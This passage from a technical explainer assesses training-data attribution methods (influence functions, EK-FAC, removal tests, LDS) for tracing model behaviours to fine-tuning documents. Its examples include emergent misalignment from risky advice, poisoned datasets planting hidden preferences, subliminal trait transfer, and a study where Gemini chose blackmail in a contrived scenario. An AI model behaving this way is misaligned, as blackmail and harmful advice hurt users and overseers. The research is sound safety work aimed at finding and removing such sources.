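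The log-odds scale doesn't change the ranking, though, because it multiplies every score by the same factor, and the ranking can select the wrong documents when many are removed. Suppose the dataset also contains five unique documents, each of which adds 0.1 points to the rate whatever else is in the data. All five rank above all 100 redundant ones. This is the right order for removing five documents, since removing the five unique ones lowers the rate by 0.5 points and removing five redundant ones lowers it by only 0.2. For removing 100 documents, the ranking selects the five unique ones and 95 redundant ones. The remaining five redundant documents keep the rate at 22%, whereas removing all 100 redundant documents would lower it to 0.5%.

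Redundancy also makes the responsible documents harder to find. In the tests with invented functions, Yu and colleagues found that TRAK recovered about 90% of the relevant documents when each function had one, but less than 10% when each had 50. Raising the number of functions while keeping the redundancy fixed had a much smaller effect. They attribute the drop with redundancy mainly to averaging scores over all the tokens in a document, which dilutes the scores of the few tokens that matter. They also suggest that gradients shrink when a model is already confident, which matches the example above, where each document's score shrinks as the rate approaches 100%.

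In data as redundant as the career advice, the summed scores of the top 20% of documents may be a poor predictor of the effect of removing a larger share.

### How well the sum works on real groups

Koh and colleagues tested the first-order prediction on groups of up to a quarter of the training data. They trained logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss, on five datasets: hospital readmissions of diabetes patients (20,000 examples), spam emails (4,137), photos of dogs and fish (1,800), handwritten digits (55,000) and sentences about chemicals and diseases (24,177). They wanted to make the approximation as inaccurate as possible, so they built groups whose members would push the model in the same direction. The groups were:

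- examples with similar values of one feature;
- clusters of examples with similar features;
- clusters of examples with similar gradients;
- random examples from one class;
- random examples from any class;
- examples with large positive influence on the loss for one test example;
- examples with large negative influence on it.

For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples, retrained without each group, and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was between 0.89 and 0.99 for every dataset and every quantity they measured. The predicted sizes were often far off, and the actual effect was usually larger than predicted, as in the example of the mean. The Newton step was much more accurate on the datasets where they could compute it.

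This result is encouraging for finding only which of several groups matters most, but the groups differed in size by a factor of 100. Larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects, and this alone produces some correlation. The correlation might be lower in a removal test, which compares sets of equal size.

Koh and colleagues found somewhat weaker results for one kind of naturally occurring group. On a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, they treated each worker's examples as a group. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects on the test loss was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text. On the chemical-disease data, where a group was all the examples labeled by one automatic rule, the rank correlation was 1.

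Their theory doesn't explain why the correlations were so high. They built artificial datasets in which the summed scores had the opposite sign to the Newton estimate, and proved that the sum can be zero while the Newton estimate is large. Even if each group contains only copies of one example, the sum has to be multiplied by a factor that varies between groups, so a group with a smaller sum can have a larger effect. They conclude that real datasets must have properties that make the approximation work, and leave open whether it works for neural networks.

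### The top of the list and the most influential set

Removing the k top-ranked documents may change the behavior less than removing some other set of k documents. Statisticians use the term "most influential set" for the set of a given size whose removal changes a result the most. It is hard to find by brute force. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that trying every set of 10 out of 100 data points would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set, and sets of 11 would take about 4.5 years.

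The usual shortcut is to score every data point, sort the scores and take the top k. Broderick and colleagues (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, used this approach to check published results in economics and found that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse some conclusions of prominent studies, even when the standard errors were small.

They also point out that repeating the analysis once without the selected points gives an exact lower bound on the worst case, because the most influential set changes the result at least as much. Similarly, the 5-point drop from removing the top-ranked 20% of the career advice is, apart from noise, a lower bound on the drop from removing the best possible set of that size. The test doesn't show how much larger that drop could be.

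Hu et al. (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that the shortcut can fail even in linear regression, where one can calculate the effect of every removal exactly, and they describe three reasons.

The influence score underestimates the effect of removing data points with high leverage, which pull the fitted line strongly towards themselves. For a point with leverage h, between 0 and 1, the true effect of removal is the predicted effect divided by 1 − h, so at h = 0.5 the true effect is twice the prediction. A point can therefore have the largest true effect without having the highest score, even when scores and true effects correlate closely across the whole dataset.

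The effects of similar points can also amplify each other. If a dataset contains c identical copies of a point, removing all of them has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. With ten copies and h = 0.09, this is 10 × 0.91/0.1 = 91 times the effect of removing one copy, while summing their individual effects would give only 10 times. A cluster of near-duplicates can therefore be the most influential set even if none of its members ranks high.

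Cancellation is the opposite problem. Removing one point can move the fitted line to the other side of a second point. Removing either point alone would raise the prediction, but once the first is gone, removing the second lowers it again. Removing both then has a smaller effect than removing only the first.

### Adding the curvature back into the ranking

Konrad and Kuschnig show how to correct the ranking when the quantity of interest is a single regression coefficient. The exact effect of removing a set R is a ratio,

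effect of removing R = Σ_{i∈R} wᵢ / (T − Σ_{i∈R} cᵢ)

where wᵢ is point i's score contribution, cᵢ is the curvature it supplies, and T is the total curvature of all the points. The numerator is proportional to the first-order prediction. The denominator is the curvature that remains, so a set can be influential because its scores are large or because little curvature is left without it.

Suppose the total curvature is 10. Points A and B each have w = 3 and c = 0.5, while points C and D each have w = 2.5 and c = 3. Ranking by w puts A and B first. Removing A and B has an effect of 6/(10 − 1) = 0.67, but removing C and D has an effect of 5/(10 − 6) = 1.25.

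The algorithm of Konrad and Kuschnig starts with A and B, the two points with the highest w, and calculates that removing them has an effect of 0.67. It then ranks all the points again by w + 0.67c. A and B now score 3.3 and C and D score 4.5, so it selects C and D, whose effect is 1.25. Ranking by w + 1.25c selects C and D again, so the algorithm stops. For a single coefficient, this always finds the best set. A language model has billions of weights, so its curvature is a matrix instead of one number, and the method doesn't apply directly. The order of documents in a ranking should still depend on the removal budget, because the curvature of each document counts more when the effect of the set is larger.

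### Ranking again after each removal

A more general remedy is to remove the top-ranked data point, refit the model, recompute all the scores, and repeat until the allowed number of points has been removed. Hu and colleagues call this the adaptive greedy algorithm. Because the new scores reflect earlier removals, the algorithm can account for cases where removing a second point would cancel the effect of the first. In their experiments, it did better than a fixed ranking in linear regression, classification, and small neural networks.

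The greedy algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best set. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five data points and a budget of three. The algorithm first removes point A, which is the most influential on its own, and can't put it back later. The best set is the three leftmost points, which don't include A. Each of them is less influential than A, but removing all three completely flattens the fitted line.

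In the redundancy example, ranking again helps only after some of the redundant documents are gone. With 100 redundant documents, each seems to contribute 0.034 points. After 50 are removed, each remaining one contributes 0.41 points and would rank above the unique documents. But if the dataset contained enough unique documents to fill the removal budget, the algorithm would remove only those, and the redundant documents' scores would never rise.

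For a language model, a researcher could remove documents in rounds, for example four rounds of 5% instead of 20% at once, retraining the model and rescoring the documents in each round. They can also look for redundancy directly by grouping similar documents and removing whole groups, including groups whose members all have middling scores. Comparing either result with a single removal of the same total size shows whether interactions between documents matter.

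### The linear datamodeling score

The most common retraining test of an attribution method doesn't remove the top-ranked documents at all. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well sums of scores predict the results of training on random subsets. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, describe the steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, each containing, for example, half of the documents.
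2. Train several models on each subset with different random seeds, and average the measurement f over them.
3. For each subset, add up the scores of the documents it contains.
4. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the sums and the averaged measurements across the M subsets.
5. Repeat this for many test inputs and average the correlations.

To measure the linear datamodeling score (LDS), Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets of the training data, trained at least five models on each, and tested them on up to about 2,000 inputs. Averaging the attribution scores over ten trained models instead of one improved the LDS considerably, especially for influence functions, TRAK and their own method, SOURCE. SOURCE divides training into segments and estimates how much of each document's effect remains after the later segments.

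*LoRIF* used the LDS, a retraining measure, to check the tail-patch on GPT-2 small. EK-FAC scored 0.39, the paper's own method (also called LoRIF) 0.34, LoGRA 0.31, TrackStar 0.26, the gradient dot product 0.06 and Rep-Sim 0.01. LoRIF and LoGRA both store a compressed gradient for each training document, and LoRIF compresses it further. EK-FAC was the most accurate but took 20 hours to score the 487 test passages, while LoRIF took less than five minutes.

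### Using it for a behavior rate

To apply the LDS to a behavior rate, researchers train models on random halves of the fine-tuning data, sample answers from each model, have the judge mark them, and correlate the resulting rates with the summed scores. Usually they have only one rate to predict, so step 5 doesn't apply and the result is a single correlation. With 100 subsets, its standard error is about 0.1, so the difference between an LDS of 0.3 and 0.4 could easily be chance.

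Noise also lowers the correlation itself. Suppose the measured rate for each subset is the true expected rate for that subset plus noise from sampling and training. If the sums of scores predicted the true rates perfectly, their correlation with the measured rates would still be only

maximum correlation = √( V_signal / (V_signal + V_noise/R) )

where V_signal is the variance of the true rates across subsets, V_noise is the noise variance of one trained model, and R is the number of models per subset. If the two variances are equal and R = 1, the maximum is √½, about 0.71. (The rank correlation is slightly lower, about 0.69.) With five models per subset, it rises to 0.91. An LDS of 0.6 could therefore come from an excellent method with noisy measurements or a mediocre one with precise measurements.

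For a behavior like harmful advice, the signal is probably much smaller than the noise. The career advice results allow a rough estimate. Removing the bottom-ranked 20% of documents instead of the top-ranked 20% changed the rate by about 15 points. If influence scores follow a bell curve and the reweighting formula holds, their standard deviation is about 21 points. But random halves of the data contain nearly the same mixture of strong and weak documents, so the rate would vary by only 21/√5,900, or about 0.3 points, depending on which half is used. With 440 answers per model and the run-to-run spread of 4 points assumed earlier, the noise is about 4.7 points. The maximum correlation is then about 0.06, and it would take about 280 models per subset to reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

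Subsets that differ more are more efficient. One could split the ranking into ten equal parts and have each subset keep five of them, chosen at random. Under the same assumptions, the true rates would vary by about 7 points between subsets, and a perfect prediction could reach a correlation of 0.83 with one model per subset. This design tests the ranking only at the level of tenths, but an effect would be easier to see at that scale. One could also correlate the sums with f itself, such as the mean log-likelihood of harmful answers, which has no sampling noise. That shows whether the scores predict f but not whether f follows the behavior rate.

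### Random subsets and the extreme top

A good LDS doesn't guarantee that removing the top-ranked documents will work, because random subsets rarely create the situations in which summed scores mispredict the effect. In the example with 100 redundant documents, a random half of the data keeps about 50 of them, and the chance that it keeps 30 or fewer is less than one in 10,000. The rate stays near 92%, so the test only measures how well the scores predict small changes around that value. The test never removes all 100, which is the case where the summed prediction misses by 96 points.

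Random removals also tend to change the weights only slightly, as Koh and colleagues point out, because the effects of the different documents partly cancel. The top-ranked documents all affect f in the same direction, so removing them changes the weights more, and the first-order approximation gets less accurate as that change grows.

Selecting the top-ranked documents adds another problem, because documents rank high partly because they are influential and partly because their scores are too high. If the scores correlate at 0.5 with the true effects, documents whose scores are two standard deviations above the average are, on average, only one standard deviation above it in their true effect. These errors partly cancel in the LDS, which averages over overestimated and underestimated documents, but selecting the top of the list favors the overestimated ones. Hu and colleagues add that the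 LDS assumes additive effects by design, so it can't measure whether a method correctly predicts interactions between documents. They therefore question whether the field should rely on such scores.

In practice, the two kinds of test often agree on which method is better. Bae and colleagues also took 100 test examples that their models classified correctly, removed the training examples ranked highest for each one, and retrained three times to see whether the model got that test example wrong. SOURCE had the best LDS on nearly all their tasks, and removing its top-ranked examples also changed more of these predictions than removing those chosen by other methods. But these models were classifiers, and each removal targeted a single prediction. A behavior rate depends on many prompts and may be influenced by thousands of documents, which makes redundancy more likely.

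### Retraining results for GPT-2

In addition to the LDS, *LoRIF* reports two retraining experiments with GPT-2 small, one with single documents and one with large groups. Both compare LoRIF with LoGRA.

The single-removal experiment took 2,550 training runs. The researchers chose 50 of the 1,024 blocks at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the blocks and one without each chosen block. Models with the same seed shared their starting weights and batches. Removing a block left its batch with seven blocks instead of eight and did not change the later batches, which matches the paired models more closely than deleting documents from a shuffled list does. The researchers averaged the change in loss on each of 487 test passages over the 50 seeds and correlated it with the scores, also averaged over the 50 full-data models.

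The mean rank correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. Even with 50 seeds, scores for single documents predicted their actual effects only moderately well. Remaining noise may explain some of the shortfall, since one block out of 1,024 has a tiny effect. The published intervals of about ±0.01 come from resampling the test passages, so they don't reflect how much the result might change with a different 50 blocks.

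For group removals, the researchers used all 232,585 blocks and picked 10 test passages. For each passage, they removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked blocks, retrained the model with three seeds and measured the change in perplexity. Removing helpful blocks should raise perplexity, and removing harmful ones should lower it.

| Blocks removed | Top-ranked, LoRIF | Top-ranked, LoGRA | Bottom-ranked, LoRIF | Bottom-ranked, LoGRA |
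|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

Both rankings work at every budget and in both directions. Shorter training can't explain the whole pattern, because removing the top-ranked blocks raised perplexity while removing the same number of bottom-ranked blocks lowered it. The experiment has no random-removal arm, so it doesn't show how much of the +13 comes from training on less data.

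The effect per block shrinks as more blocks are removed. Removing the top 128 blocks raised perplexity by about 0.007 per block, while removing the top 58,146 raised it by about 0.0002 per block, 30 times less. Some of this decline is expected, because lower-ranked blocks have lower scores. *LoRIF* reports the measured changes but not the sums of the scores, so its results can be used to check the ranking but not the size of the first-order group prediction.

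LoRIF did slightly better than LoGRA at the three larger budgets, which matches the order of their LDS results. But the differences are at most 0.4 points of perplexity, and with only 10 test passages, the intervals for top-ranked removal exclude zero only at 25%. At 128 blocks, the two methods were indistinguishable. Most removal tests on language models use budgets closer to 1% than to 50%, so the random halves in an LDS test are a poor match for them in both size and composition.

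Perplexity on one passage is also easier to predict than a behavior rate. A passage about a particular battle may depend on a few dozen related blocks, and removing the top of the list affected its perplexity much more than removing the bottom. For the bad career advice, removing the bottom of the list had the larger effect. The perplexity results show that an attribution method can rank documents by their joint effect on a specific text, but a researcher still has to test the ranking on the behavior in question.

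## When removal does no better than random

Removing top-ranked documents lowered the misalignment rate in the bad-advice experiments, where every document taught the same narrow habit. Developers more often need to explain the behavior of a model fine-tuned on a broad mixture of coding problems, math and ordinary conversation. Rosser and Lee ran removal tests on such a mixture and found that deleting the top-ranked documents generally lowered a behavior's rate no more than deleting random ones.

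If removing the top-ranked documents changes the behavior rate no more than removing random ones, the selected documents may not matter. The same result would also appear if the ranking were wrong, if the starting model already had the behavior, or if the test could not have detected an effect.

### The OLMo 3 experiment

Rosser and Lee started from the mid-train checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, which Ai2 had trained on 100 billion tokens of math, code, instruction following and reasoning traces after the main pretraining, but had not yet fine-tuned. They trained a rank-64 LoRA on a 1% sample of Ai2's fine-tuning set, about 25,000 documents in the same category proportions as the full set. The result is an imperfect copy of the published model that took little compute to train. It gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model and 14.5% for the mid-train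 checkpoint.

They looked for behaviors that distinguish the fine-tuned model from the mid-train checkpoint, partly with SURF, a tool from *Chunky Post-Training* (2026). SURF takes a written description of a failure and searches for combinations of prompt attributes that reliably produce it. They shortlisted seven behaviors: bold formatting, presenting both sides, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, validating the user's feelings, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. Each behavior had 100 test questions and a rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

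They ranked the documents in four ways:

- **Probe.** OLMo 3 32B wrote answers that strongly showed the behavior or strongly lacked it. A logistic regression learned to separate their activations, and each document's score was its average activation along the resulting direction.
- **Activation shift.** They averaged the change in activations from the mid-train to the fine-tuned model over prompts that elicit the behavior, then scored each document by how far its own activations shifted in that direction.
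- **EK-FAC.** This took about two hours on eight high-end GPUs.
- **Language-model judge.** Gemini 3 Flash read every document and scored it from −5 to 5.

The researchers deleted the top 10% or 25% of documents in each ranking, retrained from the mid-train checkpoint, and compared the result with deleting the same number at random. At 10%, the rankings did no better than random on any behavior except refusal. Deleting 25% did not remove much of the other behaviors either.

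Deleting 2,500 top-ranked documents did not reduce how often the model told users their feelings were valid. This is surprising because only about 0.2% of the documents, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". But Rosser and Lee don't report how many of those 50 each ranking placed in its top 2,500. They instructed Gemini, the judge, to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signals, such as accepting flawed premises or deferring to authority, so a document that simply comforts someone might have scored low. Deleting all 50 by keyword search, or the 300 or so that contain "feeling", would have been a more direct test.

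Deleting the probe's top documents greatly reduced references to ethical frameworks, but evidently only because fine-tuning had failed to turn the retrained model into an assistant. The model also scored like the mid-train checkpoint on the other six behaviors. If those had not been measured, the removal would have seemed to affect only the targeted behavior.

Rosser and Lee also deleted progressively more documents, using the judge's ranking for the both-sides habit. The behavior declined as the data shrank, but random deletion reduced it just as much at every step. They tested only this combination of behavior and ranking because each curve took more than two hours to produce.

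### Narrow slices, add-back and bold text

Most of the behaviors, with the exception of refusal, appeared even after training on coding problems alone. Training only on reasoning and science problems gave the same result. Bold formatting and validation of feelings also appeared, but more weakly. If a model learns to present both sides of a question from coding problems, we can't expect deleting the conversations that present both sides to stop it from doing so.

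Refusal also passed the add-back test. Adding the judge's or the probe's top-ranked quarter of the fine-tuning set to the coding data raised refusal above the level of the model retrained without the top 10%. This is the strongest causal evidence in the study, because removing top-ranked documents lowered refusal and adding them back raised it again. However, the test lacks a control that adds back a random quarter, which would contain about a quarter of the set's refusals and might also restore some of the behavior. Only the difference in refusal between adding the top-ranked quarter and adding a random one would measure what the ranking contributed.

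The most direct intervention was on bold formatting. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from the training documents, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. A commenter on their post tried a quick replication with Claude and got a partly conflicting result. Removing bold from the right documents lowered the share, but removing it from the coding data alone did not. The commenter also could not reproduce the original rise from 29% to 96%, and measured 69% for the mid-train checkpoint when using a chat template. If 69% is correct, fine-tuning added only 27 points, which is the most that deleting fine-tuning documents could be expected to remove. The commenter suggested that different questions might explain the discrepancy and warned that the replication could contain errors.

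### The positive control

Rosser and Lee checked their rankings on data where they knew the source of the behavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 benign conversations. They used each method to select 6,000 documents to delete, then retrained the model and asked it eight questions 100 times each. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Documents deleted by | Risky examples deleted | Risky share of the remaining data | Misalignment rate |
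|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0 | 50.0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 49.7% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 29.2% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 32.4% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 23.6% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 2.7% | 0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% | 0% |

Random deletion lowered the rate by 4.8 points even though it left the mixture unchanged, probably because the model trained on half as many documents. Deleting the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered the rate by 6.6 points compared with no deletion, but random deletion produced nearly three quarters of that drop.

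The remaining difference between EK-FAC and random deletion is 1.8 points. With 800 answers per condition, its standard error is

√(0.139 × 0.861/800 + 0.122 × 0.878/800) = 0.017, or 1.7 points

so the difference is about one standard error and could easily be chance. Detecting a true effect of this size 80% of the time would take about 5,500 answers per condition, even if no other noise existed. The real uncertainty is larger, because there were only eight questions and Rosser and Lee report only one rate per condition. The published rates are also not multiples of 1/800, so the calculation of the rates probably left out some answers.

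The share of risky examples a method caught did not determine how well it worked. EK-FAC caught 71% of them and the activation ranking caught 68%, but misalignment was twice as high after EK-FAC's deletion. The 6-point gap is more than four standard errors of answer sampling, though differences between training runs could explain part of it. EK-FAC may have found the risky examples that contributed less to misalignment. The opposite happened with the bad career advice, where EK-FAC's selection was less accurate than a classifier's but lowered the rate slightly more.

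The control shows that the judge, the probe and the activation ranking can find a large, distinctive source of bad behavior. It is weaker evidence about the main experiment, which deleted 10% or 25% of the data instead of half. If a perfect ranking deleted 10% of the control mixture, all 1,200 deleted documents would be risky, but the risky share would fall only from 50% to 44%, and the model might stay about as misaligned as before. So a perfect ranking could fail the 10% test on this data too. A better-matched control would plant a few hundred documents that cause a known behavior among the 25,000, then delete 10% or 25% of the data, as in the main experiment.

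### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation for the null result | Check | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model already had the behavior | Prefill the start of its answers, or start from an earlier checkpoint | It shows the behavior as soon as it writes like an assistant |
| Nearly all the data teaches the behavior | Train on narrow slices of the data | Every slice produces it, even from a starting model without it |
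| The ranking is wrong | Positive control and add-back | The ranking misses planted documents, or its top documents don't restore the behavior |
| The removal budget is too small | Removal curve | The ranked and random curves separate at larger budgets |
| The test is too noisy | More training seeds and answers | The interval around the difference includes the effect one hoped to find |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The coding-only result, for example, supports the first two in the table. Coding answers might teach the behavior indirectly, or any assistant-like data might bring out a persona the model already had. Rosser and Lee lean towards the persona explanation.

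### Behaviors that were there before fine-tuning

The mid-train checkpoint often loses focus instead of answering, so its scores may be low only because it doesn't act like a chatbot. To test this, Rosser and Lee started its reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening in its own traces. In a separate check, they counted only the answers that a judge rated usable. These checks brought the checkpoint closer to the fine-tuned model on every behavior and closed the gap entirely on some. A clear gap remained for bold formatting, validation of feelings, and refusal, the three behaviors that coding data alone reproduced least well. The prefill did not raise refusal at all.

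The filter leaves few answers to compare. Only 4 to 30 of the mid-train checkpoint's 100 answers passed it, depending on the behavior.

In a second kind of prefill, with longer openings, Rosser and Lee took answers in which the published model showed a behavior, cut them off just before it appeared, and had both models continue. The mid-train checkpoint usually went on to show the behavior too, except for refusal and validation of feelings. It can therefore produce the behavior after a suitable lead-up, but the test doesn't show whether it would write that lead-up itself, because the published model wrote the openings.

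Another commenter pointed out that much of OLMo's mid-training data resembles its fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee agreed, noting that mid-training included Tulu 3, an earlier collection that Ai2 reused for the fine-tuning set. The model may therefore have already seen documents similar to those they deleted from the fine-tuning data, so they repeated some experiments from the checkpoint before mid-training. That model gave a usable assistant answer only 0.6% of the time. After four times as much fine-tuning, it behaved like an assistant and showed mostly the same behaviors.

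Removal worked somewhat better from this earlier checkpoint for both behaviors tested, both-sides framing and validation of feelings, most clearly for validation at the 10% budget. Training on a narrow slice also reproduced less of the full model's behavior than it did from the mid-train checkpoint. Both findings suggest that mid-training explains part of the null result. But models with lower behavior scores often scored lower as assistants too, so some of the improvement may come from a general loss of ability. The earlier checkpoint may also have already learned some assistant-like behavior, because its pretraining data may contain plenty of text that reads like an assistant's.

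### Rankings that point to the wrong documents

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, conclude that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful answers mixed with 230 benign ones. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 0.24% to about 90%, while benign data alone left it at 0.48%, so the 20 harmful examples caused the change. They checked how often the top-ranked training example for a harmful answer was itself harmful. Three gradient-based methods succeeded 0.1%, 0.3% and 7.3% of the time, compared with 8% for random choice, while Rep-Sim, which compares activations, succeeded 97.7% of the time. When harmful and benign examples were equally common, the gradient methods succeeded more than 90% of the time.

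Of the three gradient methods, DataInf and LiSSA approximate the curvature, and the third leaves it out. The paper doesn't test EK-FAC. It also doesn't retrain after removing the top-ranked examples, though Li and colleagues did train on selected subsets of three other datasets. The subsets Rep-Sim selected gave better accuracy on recognizing emotions and transforming sentences, and all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic problems.

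Two of their three explanations for the failures are that fine-tuning may not have converged, which makes the gradients unreliable, and that the damping λ overwhelms the curvature. If H has curvature in only a few directions, then (H + λI)⁻¹ equals 1/λ in all the others, and the influence score becomes little more than a dot product of gradients. But the curvature still matters in those few directions. With λ = 0.1, (H + λI)⁻¹ multiplies a gradient by 0.91 in a direction with curvature 1 and by 10 in a flat direction. For the Gauss-Newton version of H, the gradients of the training documents lie in the curved directions, so this scaling can change the ranking unless λ is much larger than the curvature there.

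The explanation they consider most fundamental is that changes in the weights don't track changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on benign data and on harmful data moved Llama's weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. This comparison ignores direction, and the two fine-tuned models had moved in different directions, ending up 0.18 apart. The influence score multiplies the shift in the weights by ∇f, so two shifts of equal length can have very different scores. The evidence therefore counts more against the particular approximations than against the definition of influence. Paulo and colleagues' removal tests are also evidence against concluding that these methods fail in general, since removing documents ranked by either EK-FAC or gradient cosine changed the misalignment rate.

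Rankings can fail even when the data certainly caused the behavior. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data that appears unrelated to that trait. They gave a teacher model a liking for a certain animal, had it write number sequences, and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student then named that animal as its favorite more often. They trained ten students per condition, so noise between training runs is a less likely explanation for a null result here than in the OLMo 3 study.

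EK-FAC worked well for a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B. Training on the top-ranked 30% of the sequences produced the full effect, and training on only low-ranked ones pushed the preference below the original model's. For elephants, EK-FAC separated the sequences much less clearly in the same model. On OLMo 3 7B, training on the top or bottom tenth of the sequences made almost no difference with any method, except for dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

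Scoring individual tokens worked better. When the researchers kept each sequence but masked low-scoring tokens from the loss, EK-FAC separated influential from uninfluential data in every setting, to varying degrees. They suggest that most of the signal comes from a small share of tokens spread over many sequences, and that averaging over a sequence dilutes it. The token results on OLMo 3 suggest that document-level removal tests may fail partly because they remove whole documents, not only because the scores are poor. Someone whose test fails could therefore mask the highest-scoring tokens before concluding that the behavior has no identifiable source in the data.

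### Other documents that fill the gap

Removal can fail even when a ranking identifies the right documents, because the model generalizes from the documents that remain. The clearest demonstration is *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studied three unwanted traits of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when told repeatedly that it is wrong, doubting that the year is really 2026, and choosing blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

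The team fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning set and varied which models wrote the answers, instead of ranking documents. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not with OLMo's original answers, which other models had written. The prompts were the same, so the answers must have caused the difference. Distress hardly depended on which models wrote the answers.

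The team then mixed the two sets of answers. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers to these prompts and OLMo's answers to the rest produced the trait, and the reverse removed it. But when the team deleted the selected prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, the trait hardly changed.

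The replacement answers give the model a counterexample, while deletion leaves it to infer how to treat a date from thousands of other Gemini answers. Google DeepMind describes this as adjacent behavior leaking in to fill the gap. A removal test alone would have suggested that the date prompts don't matter. The swap shows that answers to these prompts can determine the behavior, but not that the behavior originally came from them.

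The blackmail result is less specific. Almost every subset of Gemini answers increased blackmail, including refusals on just 89 of the 10,000 prompts, so the increase from role-play answers alone is little evidence that role-play in particular matters. The team calls its results preliminary and chose the subsets by guessing what might matter. Applying the same four mixtures to a ranking's top documents, with a random set of prompts for comparison, would test the ranking without relying on deletion alone.

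The team lists seven possible reasons why filtering fails, ranging from mild examples that a filter misses to a persona already established in pretraining. Its experiments count against subliminal learning, because the teacher and student started from different weights, but they don't show whether the cause is a persona or simpler generalization.

In a related case, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that removing suspicious samples from a poisoned dataset did not reliably stop a model trained on the rest from acquiring the planted preference. A commenter on Rosser and Lee's post who had worked on *Phantom Transfer* suspects that both results have the same cause. The commenter's hypothesis is that features scattered throughout the text make the model adopt a persona along with its other traits, such as a preference for Catholicism in one case and for bold text in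 the other. Deleting the documents that visibly show a trait would then leave most of the persona's cues in place.

In their reply, Rosser and Lee called this reasonable for their own results but favored a different account of Phantom Transfer, in which the meaning of every document leans slightly toward the planted preference, perhaps so subtly that only an expert on the subject would notice. Draganov and colleagues propose that models learn common associations in pretraining between subtle patterns of wording and the subjects of these preferences, but they leave open which features are causal. A useful test, which Rosser and Lee also pointed to, is to trace traits that are unusual to one model and train on answers from different teachers, as Google DeepMind did. If a trait follows the teacher's answers, pretraining alone can't explain it.

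### Too little power to see an effect

Rosser and Lee measured each behavior with about 100 answers. For a behavior rate near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7 points, so a single comparison would reliably detect only drops of about 20 points or more. Many of the individual null results therefore don't rule out a useful effect. The results across behaviors are stronger evidence than any single result. When the difference is averaged over the six behaviors other than refusal, the standard error from answer sampling falls to about 3 points, so a method that lowered all six by 8 points more than random deletion would probably have stood out. Differences between training runs would increase the drop needed for detection.

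A test can also show less when the model has little of the behavior to remove. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared filtering out 244 of 1,000 examples based on predicted misalignment with deleting 244 at random. Filtering did better on Qwen3.5-4B and Nemotron 3 Super, but random deletion did better on GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 and Nemotron had very little misalignment to remove, only about 0.013 on the paper's measure. The paper points to a separate experiment with planted harmful data as the one with a large enough effect.

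Before ranking any documents, a researcher can check whether removal could show a clear effect by measuring the behavior in the starting model and in several models trained on the full data with different seeds. If fine-tuning raises the rate by 5 points and the full-data models differ from each other by 4 points, even a perfect ranking will be hard to tell from a random one. In that case, choosing a behavior that fine-tuning changes more, or training with more seeds, is better than trying another attribution method.
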